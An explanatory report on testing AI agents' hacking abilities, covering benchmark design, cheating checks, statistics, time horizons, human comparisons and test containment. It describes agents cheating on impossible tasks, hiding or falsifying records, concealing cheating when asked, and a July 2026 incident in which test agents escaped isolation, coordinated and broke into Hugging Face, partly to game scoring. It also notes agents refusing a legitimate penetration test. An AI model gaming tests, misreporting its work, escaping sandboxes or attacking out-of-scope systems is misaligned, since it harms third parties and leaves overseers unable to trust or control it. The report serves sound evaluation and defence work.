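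CAISI also rewrote its instructions to agents. The old CVE-Bench rules barred agents from looking up further details of the flaw, but didn't state that they had to exploit it. The new rules allow agents to inspect the program's source code, as a human researcher would, and explicitly count causing the right effect without exploiting that flaw as a failure. Clear rules make comparisons between models fairer, because scores otherwise partly measure how each model interprets ambiguous instructions.

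### Failures that do not show a lack of skill

An agent can score zero for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a broken task, a tool that stops working, or a hosting company mistakenly serving a weaker version of the model. AISI warns that a pass rate alone can hide such faults and does not show how much better the model might do with further elicitation.

Broken tasks can also encourage cheating. AISI once accidentally made a cyber task unsolvable by misconfiguring it. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. Running the known solution before the test would have revealed the fault.

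Models may also behave differently if they notice they are being tested. A model might hold back, or it might take risks it would avoid in a real network. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out which organisation was running it, despite some precautions. Evaluators can search transcripts for remarks about being tested, but a model may notice without writing anything down. Removing obvious clues, such as a machine called "target", reduces the problem but doesn't show how much remains.

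### Checking the result

Evaluators need to look at what the agent did, because asking it whether it cheated is a poor check. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models did not reliably mention their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. It was often missing from their written reasoning too.

There are usually too many transcripts for people to read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system where three AI models review each transcript, rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and point to the suspicious messages. CAISI counted cases with an average confidence of at least 5 and had people confirm the successful ones. The models were much more reliable when they had the intended solution for comparison. A range like Zero Energy has no intended solution, so people would have to examine more of its transcripts themselves.

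In AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues require evidence from the target, which protects against invented successes. But evaluators also have to check the method. GPT-4o's flood of random data would have passed a check of the result alone, because the server did stop responding.

Private or newly written tasks prevent agents from finding published answers, but not from finding a flag left in a file. Testers can check for memorised answers by giving a model the questions without tools. *Beyond Success Rate* did this for the recorded break-ins, and some models answered a substantial share of the questions correctly. The defensive scores above therefore probably overstate those models' skill at investigation.

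Evaluators can also check their results with a deliberately impossible task, since any success on it must come from cheating or a grading fault. NIST describes work at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which some leading models cheated on most of the impossible versions of common tests. Before trusting a failure, the evaluator should run the known solution on the same machines, with the same tools and network limits as the agent, to confirm that the task can be solved and that the grading program recognises a real success.

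### What ten attempts can show

If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its score is 30%, but its true success rate, the share it would achieve over very many attempts, could be much higher or lower. The exact 95% interval, a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 7% to 65%. At the lower end, an agent would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time. At the upper end, it would succeed three times or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

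The calculation is simple if every attempt succeeds. An agent with a true success rate of *p* succeeds 12 times in a row with probability *p*^12, which equals 2.5% when *p* is about 74%. The table applies the same method to AISI's results.

| Result | Example | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | Claude Mythos 5 on Doing Life | 3–56% |
| 3 of 10 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on Doing Life; Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 7–65% |
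| 6 of 10 | Newer version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 26–88% |
| 11 of 11 | GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | 72–100% |
| 12 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 74–100% |

On The Last Ones, the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and the older version in three of ten. If the two versions were equally good, chance would still split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. These results alone therefore don't show that the newer version is better. AISI has other evidence, since the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one had not.

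More attempts would narrow the intervals. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 attempts, which would cost about $17,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per attempt on Zero Energy. AISI has published a tool called optstop that saves money by ending runs where the estimate is already precise and continuing where it isn't. Evaluators have to choose the stopping rule in advance, because continuing until the model does well would overstate its success rate.

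### Why one range says little about other networks

The intervals describe further attempts on the same range under the same conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes are good evidence that it would usually succeed on Zero Energy again. They are much weaker evidence of how it would perform against a hospital or a bank, because all 12 attempts were against the same machines with the same weaknesses.

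*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. On this view, Zero Energy is a sample of one network, however often AISI attacks it. Even if AISI had picked it at random from all company networks, success on this one network would give a 95% interval from 2.5% to 100% for the share of networks the model could take over. Because AISI built Zero Energy for the test, the result does not justify even that wide interval.

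*Beyond Success Rate* made 117 attempts with most models, but these covered only 39 different tasks, so they provide less evidence than attempts at 117 different tasks would. The same applies to repeated tries in the same hijacking scenario. NIST's February 2026 report, AI 800-3, covers statistical models that estimate how much of the variation in results comes from task difficulty. An evaluator with a fixed budget who wants to generalise should usually add tasks or networks before adding attempts. Two models are easier to compare if both face the same tasks, since differences in difficulty then affect both.

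### Averages, best attempts and steps

Two agents with the same average success rate can score very differently when each task is attempted several times. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the tasks and never the others, while a second has a 50% chance on every task. Both average 50%. If a task counts as solved when any of three attempts succeeds, the first agent still scores 50% but the second scores 87.5%. If all three attempts must succeed, the first again scores 50% and the second scores 12.5%.

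The best result from several attempts is a suitable measure when an attacker can retry without being caught, as in the earlier calculation for repeated hijacking attempts. The average is more useful if the first failure would alert the victim. Liu and colleagues plot both, along with the range from the best run to the worst. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), based on tests of 14 models, reports that models' consistency and other aspects of reliability have improved much less than their accuracy. A better average therefore doesn't mean that each attempt has become more dependable.

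Step counts show how far failed attempts got, but their average can mislead too. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps on The Last Ones in AISI's tests, but that includes three complete attacks of 32 steps. Its other seven attempts must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16. Reporting the number of steps in every attempt would show this.

### A reporting checklist

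NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers much of what an evaluator should report. CAISI invited comments on it until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft has three parts, on choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. The table matches a short checklist for cyber tests with the numbered practices in the draft.

| What to report | NIST draft practice |
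|---|---|
| The claim that the test should support, and whether the score is comparable or the model's best | 1.1 and 1.2, objectives and choice of benchmark |
| Model version, host, scaffold, tools, internet access and hints | 2.1, test design and settings |
| Limits on tokens, time and money, with scores at several budgets | 2.1, including cost control |
| Whether safeguards were on, and the number of refusals | 2.1, test design and settings |
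| Attempts per task, and the rule for combining them | 2.1, number of trials |
| Checks for cheating and broken tasks, and any excluded attempts | 2.4, debugging; 3.2, sharing details |
| A 95% interval, and the number of different tasks or networks | 3.1, statistical analysis |
| What the result does not cover | 3.3, qualified claims |

The checklist is stricter than the draft in some places. Princeton's researchers object that the draft treats repeated attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and they want repeated attempts to be required. The draft lists releasing transcripts only as an emerging practice. This caution makes sense because a transcript of a successful attack could help criminals. CAISI suggests that evaluators who can't publish transcripts should at least describe their settings and how they looked for cheating.

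The draft also fits some cyber tests better than others. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) says that automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks that stay the same and have answers a program can verify. Cybench meets that description, but a range with AI defenders doesn't, because the defenders may act differently in each attempt. A report on such a range should therefore also give the defenders' model, instructions and budget.

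A claim can include its limits and still be short. For Zero Energy, it might read: "In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra, without OpenAI's product safeguards, took control of the research systems in 12 of 12 attempts (95% interval 74–100%), at a median cost of $168. A faulty router gave it access to the internal network, nobody responded to alerts, and we tested only one network." The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that insurers and regulators increasingly use such results. Many of these readers will never read the technical report, so the limits need to be in the same paragraph as the score.

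## Comparing agents with human attackers

Comparing agents with people can help readers interpret a success rate, which means little unless they know how hard the task is. The time an expert needs for a task gives a rough measure of its difficulty. A contest on the same target shows whether agents or professionals do better. A trial in which only some people have an AI shows how much it adds to their ability. The results can differ for the same model, since an agent that is worse than a professional may still help a beginner a great deal.

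### How the time-horizon method works

A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and had both people and agents attempt them. They recorded how long the successful people took and how often each agent succeeded. For each agent they then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

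*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × *d*)), where *d* = log₂(*H* / *t*)

*P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *d* is the number of times the task length must double to reach the horizon. The slope, *b*, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of human time, going from five minutes to ten changes *d* by the same amount as going from five hours to ten.

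Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.7 per doubling. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so e^(0.7*d*) must equal 4. That makes *d* about 1.98, and 120 minutes halved 1.98 times is about 30 minutes. With this slope, each halving of the task length roughly doubles the odds of success:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
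| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The same formula puts the 99% horizon at about 76 seconds, but no existing test could confirm that. METR (2026), in a January note on the method's limits, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths. The 80% horizon is not a separate measurement either, because the fitted curve has only two parameters. If an agent improves on very long tasks, the curve can flatten and the agent's 80% horizon can fall.

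A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, which agents usually finish much faster. The horizon applies only to tasks like those in the test, run in the same way. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resembled AISI's own and the model had 2.5 million tokens for each.

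Estimates of an agent's time horizon depend heavily on whose times are used as the human baseline. In an early estimate for hacking, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) found a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models of July 2025. Many of the human times behind that estimate came from CTF competitions, or from guesses based on them, and a competition records how long the fastest team took. If a typical expert needs an hour for a puzzle that the winning team solved in ten minutes, an agent that solves it is credited with a ten-minute task. Peters later agreed that this could explain much of the difference from METR's longer horizons in software.

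### How fast the horizon is growing

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. At the slower rate, the horizon grows about 2.8 times in one year and 8 times in two, compared with about 5.9 times and 34 times at the faster rate.

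Other estimates since 2024 are closer to AISI's second figure. They include one by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Cyber, models of the past five years | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
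| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research (The Decoder) | Cyber, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research (The Decoder) | Cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's results, as AISI fitted them | Software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

To check whether a single model was responsible for its second estimate of the doubling time, AISI left out each model in turn, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. In May 2026, AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

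A trend is safer to rely on than any one horizon. If every human timing were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend becomes inaccurate when the errors grow with task length. Overestimating the times for only the longest tasks makes recent models look too capable and progress look too fast. METR acknowledges this risk in its note, because most of its longer tasks have only estimated times.

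The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task collection for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises yearly growth from about 10-fold to about 17-fold.

### Why the method ran out of long tasks

To locate a model's horizon, testers need tasks both shorter and longer than it. AISI's collection had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token cap. Its curve doesn't fall within the range of the data, so its horizon could be 15 hours or 100.

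The data on human performance was also limited. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It had few timings for the six longest tasks. Timing a day-long task takes a skilled person a day, and several people have to do it before the average is reliable.

METR ran into the same problem with software. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. Correcting a mistake in METR's curve fitting lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

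In its newer estimate, from mid-2026, AISI puts the best models' horizon for 80% reliability at roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is longer than any task in AISI's collection in May, so it probably depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

METR has since added much longer tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes open-ended work that a program cannot easily grade. Models were asked to design new AI tests, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Much of hacking resembles the easily checked work that models do well, since an intruder can see at once whether a password works, but deciding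 which of a company's thousand machines is worth a week's effort is closer to the open-ended work they do badly.

Agents and humans are also harder to compare on longer tasks. METR points out that most months-long human projects involve other people, while its own tasks do not. An expert on a long penetration test may ask colleagues for advice or call the client. Evaluators have to decide whether the agent may do the same, and their decision changes what a "three-month task" means.

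### Agents and professionals on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared agents directly with human experts, rather than timing the experts separately. The test took place on the computer science networks of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Ten professionals each received $2,000 and the same access as an ordinary student. They had four days, and the researchers counted up to ten hours of active work.

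The agents had the same kind of machine and the same access. Six were existing combinations of model and scaffold. The researchers, from Stanford University, Carnegie Mellon University and Gray Swan, also built a new scaffold called ARTEMIS. It has a supervisor that assigns tasks to sub-agents, up to eight at once in this study, and a separate step that checks each finding before submission. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

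The score for each vulnerability combined the skill needed to find and exploit it with its severity, from 1 point for a minor finding to 8 for a critical one. The table shows some of the results.

| Participant | Reports | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
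| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, beating nine of the ten professionals. Its rank depends partly on the scoring. It would also have come second on severity alone, but third on either technical skill or the number of valid findings. The GPT-5 version beat five of the ten. Three of the existing agents found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled during reconnaissance.

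False reports were the agents' clearest weakness. The ten professionals got 2 of 71 reports wrong, while the two versions of ARTEMIS got 7 of 22 wrong. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in when the server had only sent it back to the login page. The scoring formula does not penalize such mistakes, although a client would have to pay someone to investigate each one.

The cost comparison is less favourable to agents than the headline figures suggest. Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, based on average American pay. The $18 rate is for the GPT-5 version, which half the professionals beat. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Over ten hours at these rates, each valid finding cost about $66 for that version, $46 for the best professional and $30 for the GPT-5 version. The agents' figures exclude the cost of the researcher who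 watched each run.

The contest also revealed a difference between scaffolds that a collection of CTF challenges had not. On Cybench, GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a simpler scaffold, and the researchers attributed the gap to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 scored nearly three times as much in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. When the researchers later gave GPT-5 in ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found all of them at least once. Apparently it had been able to exploit them but had failed to identify where to look.

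All the models are now out of date, so the study is weak evidence of how today's agents would rank. Each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, and one more critical finding would have put the second-best professional ahead of ARTEMIS. A real penetration test usually lasts one or two weeks, and people might outperform the agents with that much time. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. This helped both people and agents, but it may have helped agents more, since they can probe several machines at once and might have set off more alarms.

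### How much an AI adds to a person

Uplift is the difference that access to an AI makes to what a person can do. If 30% of beginners complete an attack with an AI and 12% complete it without one, the uplift is 18 percentage points. Measuring uplift requires testing people both with and without the AI, because a model's score alone does not show what its users could have done without it.

AISI commissioned such a trial from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 people hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026 (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Half had access to 2025 AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The trial used three attack chains, each a series of steps that made up a complete attack.

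The AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed the chains. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical experience. Novices who finished a challenge were also 2.2 times as fast with AI, but that difference was not significant either.

These results do not show that the AI was useless. Suppose a trial has 40 novices in each group and about half of them complete the task. Chance alone would often produce a gap of 10 or 15 percentage points between the groups, and only a gap of about 22 points would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so those could not reveal a modest benefit either.

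Counting the steps attackers complete can reveal help from AI that counting only completed attacks misses. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, where the AI may have given them basic knowledge or the confidence to continue. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, comparing the groups task by task, also found that the AI group got further, but the difference was not statistically significant.

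*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND in June 2026, reported a very different result. It tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the challenges from the first trial, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, while people in the first trial had up to eight hours. The whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a program froze.

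The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Aguirre and colleagues compared people with and without a chatbot. A chatbot's user has to understand its advice, type the commands and describe what went wrong, and a novice can fail at any of these. Half the people with a chatbot also had requests refused. Claude Code runs the commands and reads the errors itself, so the user's lack of skill matters much less.

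RAND changed both how the models were used and the models themselves, which had improved, so the studies cannot show how much each change contributed. Researchers could separate the two effects by running the older models as agents and giving people the newer ones as chatbots.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is plausible, but they tested the agent without a new group of novices. Real beginners might give it the wrong goal or stop too early. One model also used progress that another had left on a target, so at least one of the times and costs may be too low. A third trial that randomly assigned novices to work with or without an agent would measure the uplift directly. It would need harder challenges with active defenders, because if the agent can solve everything alone, the trial can't show what a skilled user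 adds.

### Whether human time measures difficulty for a machine

Time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI. The university study contains a clear exception. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page with buttons and a screen image, but ARTEMIS, which worked through text commands, missed it. ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that every professional had missed because their browsers refused to open its page.

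Horizons can differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's note reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection. Some of those declines could be chance, but so many would be surprising if difficulty were a single scale and each new model moved further up it.

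Even within one kind of work, a benchmark may be easier than the job it represents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as the horizon for Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a different index, which may account for some of the gap, and the work was AI research, not hacking. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a ten-hour benchmark horizon can do jobs of that length in practice.

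Still, AISI found a link between human time and the tokens an agent needs, which suggests that human time is a meaningful measure of difficulty. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, an agent needed about five to ten times as many tokens for a task that took a person ten times as long. But the comparison includes only tasks that at least one agent solved. It would leave out a task that takes a person five minutes but that no agent solved, and such tasks are the strongest evidence against the method.

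The usual reply is that no other common scale works better. Tokens are easy to count, but the number a task needs changes as models become more efficient. Money is another option, but METR's note mentions a set of paid programming jobs in which the price had no relation to a model's success rate. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* discusses whether AI judges could estimate how long tasks would take people. The judges would be cheap to use on thousands of tasks, but someone would still have to check their estimates against real timings. AISI keeps its human baselines because it considers them more objective than the alternatives.

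That reply justifies using human time to track progress on one fixed collection of similar tasks, but not a single time horizon for "hacking", which includes reading code, operating web pages and deceiving staff. Testers could publish a separate horizon for each kind of task, along with the number of tasks and timed experts used to estimate it. Some of those horizons would have very wide uncertainty intervals, but readers would at least see which parts of an attack nobody has measured well.

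## Keeping the test from harming others

A realistic attack test gives a capable AI agent a goal, tools and plenty of time, often with its usual safety filters off. If the agent gets out of the test network, it can attack organisations that never agreed to take part. That happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues in which agents try to turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, on isolated machines without internet access. They could install software only through a shared internal package service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used this service to leave one another messages, and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They then found login details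 that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and used these along with other flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems.

Researchers at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI states in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of the systems that process datasets for Hugging Face and copied four private collections of Hugging Face's code. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

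The agents apparently wanted to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which were impossible, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Agents soon worked out the hidden flags from the benchmark's public code, but they had also read that a second check would reject a flag unless the agent had used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers, while OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions. The agents gained nothing either way, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check.

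The two explanations suggest different remedies. Removing published answers would not stop an agent trying to study the scoring. Rewarding agents for reporting that a task looks broken would help in both cases, and OpenAI is expanding this kind of training.

Wijk and colleagues' counts are more certain than their account of the motive. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had AI agents do much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions.

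OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, a team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that it could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

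Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, KQED reports, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on 20 July. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that someone had alerted the FBI by then.

OpenAI then stopped the test, restricted access to the research model that had led the attack, and began to rebuild its test environment with two separate layers of network isolation. It now requires software to monitor its strongest models' written reasoning during tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident.

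### Legal consequences

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from its risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

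In *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Huo (2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The early warnings support his claim, and OpenAI admits that some of them should have led to an earlier response. Its investigation also found that agents in unrelated research had used strangers' Hugging Face credentials in May, although the company may not have known this at the time.

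Other labs have had similar problems. Siddik describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from another company's CTF environment and got into real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described the environment as an offline simulation. These cases support OpenAI's claim that the problem is widespread, but they don't show that OpenAI's own precautions were adequate.

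Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and is assessing their replies. Formal investigations could begin in December or January, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. If it doesn't, the law would offer the least protection during testing, when models often have the fewest safeguards.

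In the United States, Alabama has opened its own investigation. Fifteen states have also jointly demanded more information (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

### The October 2026 practices

In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary incident practices, which *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes as the US government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments for AI models. The practices especially concern unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, according to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026). The table matches the ten practices with events in the Hugging Face case.

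| Stage | Practice | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Agents in separate runs shared one package service and, at first, one login |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff | The team that saw the warning signs in May did not make their importance clear to the leaders who handled the July outage |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on this test |
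| Detect | 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Investigators received over a thousand transcripts, but the records missed a small share of the activity |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | OpenAI reported a full shutdown of the model family by 23 July, then found another version in use and stopped it on 29 July |
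| Recover | 7. Checking containment before restarting | Agents reached the internet a day after the tests resumed |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI told it who was responsible |
| Report | 9. Notifying government | The FBI received an alert before OpenAI noticed the attack |
| Report | 10. Informing the public | OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and published a full report on 26 August |

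NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority, and information sharing as an ongoing exchange that helps others prevent similar incidents.

### How the technical controls would have helped

The first technical control is least privilege. In May, agents left messages using a login that OpenAI had given them for installing software, so they did not have to break in. Stricter permissions alone might not have prevented this. Wijk and colleagues point out that agents later rebuilt the message board with only the access they needed to install packages.

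The agents could communicate because they shared the service. With single-use infrastructure, each run has its own machines and services, which are deleted afterward, so agents have no common place to leave notes. Deletion also removes whatever earlier agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys from the earlier attack in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access.

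NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend that traffic to destinations on the allowlist pass through a monitored gateway. OpenAI had already blocked direct connections to the internet, but the package service had limited internet access, and the agents got it to send requests for them. An evaluator therefore has to check what each approved destination can itself connect to.

A written scope defines which systems the agent may attack. Some agents left the message board because they judged the attack unethical, but others recognised that Hugging Face was probably out of scope and continued anyway. Still, OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and scaffold from its public products could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. A reduction of that size would leave seven attackers out of 700, which might still be enough to do serious damage.

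Stopping a test quickly requires a working stop mechanism and a person with clear authority to use it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the attack at about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. At that average pace, agents would take about 80 more actions in 30 minutes. The most severe alerts should therefore trigger an automatic stop, which OpenAI is working towards.

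Finally, the incident supports the guidance's assumption that agents will often find weaknesses. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the agents combined several unknown flaws to escape. Such an environment should therefore be designed to contain agents even after one part fails. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend testing controls with both people and AI before relying on them. They advise using AI for these tests only where an agent that leaves its scope could not harm critical systems, because the test itself can go wrong.

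### Control incidents and near-misses

A control incident occurs when an agent breaches its operator's limits without instructions from the operator or an attacker. It can happen during development, testing or use, and it need not affect an outsider. A near-miss falls short of a control incident but presents "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. For example, on 8 May an OpenAI agent that could not open some files it needed for a spreadsheet task tried to get internet access through the package service. The attempt failed, but it was a warning of what agents would do later.

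An agent on a cyber range might read a planted instruction to attack a supplier's server and obey it. This hijacking would not count as the primary cause of a control incident, but the supplier would still have suffered a cybersecurity incident. The two terms overlap because a control incident concerns the AI system that causes an event, while a cybersecurity incident concerns the computer system that the event harms.

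This distinction helps investigators find the right remedy. A hijacked agent needs better protection from hostile text, while an agent that acted without instructions may need different training. Investigators may not know the cause in the first hour, so an evaluator should stop the agent and warn the supplier before deciding which category applies. Someone independent should review the choice of category, because a company could make its record look better by blaming a hostile prompt.

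The boundary is less clear when agents influence each other. In July, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent posted "GO". If the second agent counts as an adversarial source, the first was following instructions. But neither OpenAI nor an outside attacker had directed the second agent, so the whole episode is still a control incident.

The Anthropic cases are harder to classify. If an operator tells a model that everything it can reach is simulated, the model could attack a real company while following instructions. The guidance mentions exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error as a possible control incident, but whether these cases qualify is debatable. A standard could settle this by counting every attack on a system without its owner's consent as a control incident, whatever the agent's instructions.

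### A sequence for evaluators

Siddik proposes that before a run, evaluators check its scope, tools and network routes and decide who can pause it and who must notify others. They would then keep records during the run. The sequence below combines those steps with the October practices and lessons from the Hugging Face case.

| When | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Write down the objective, permitted targets and people who can stop the run | A dated document with the target owners' consent |
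| Before | List every tool, login and network route, including routes through shared services | An inventory with a reason for each item |
| Before | Try forbidden connections from the agent's starting point | Logs showing that each attempt failed |
| Before | Run the known solutions, and give agents a way to report impossible tasks | A successful run for each task, or a note that no solution is known |
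| Before | Practise stopping all the agents | The time between the order and the last recorded action |
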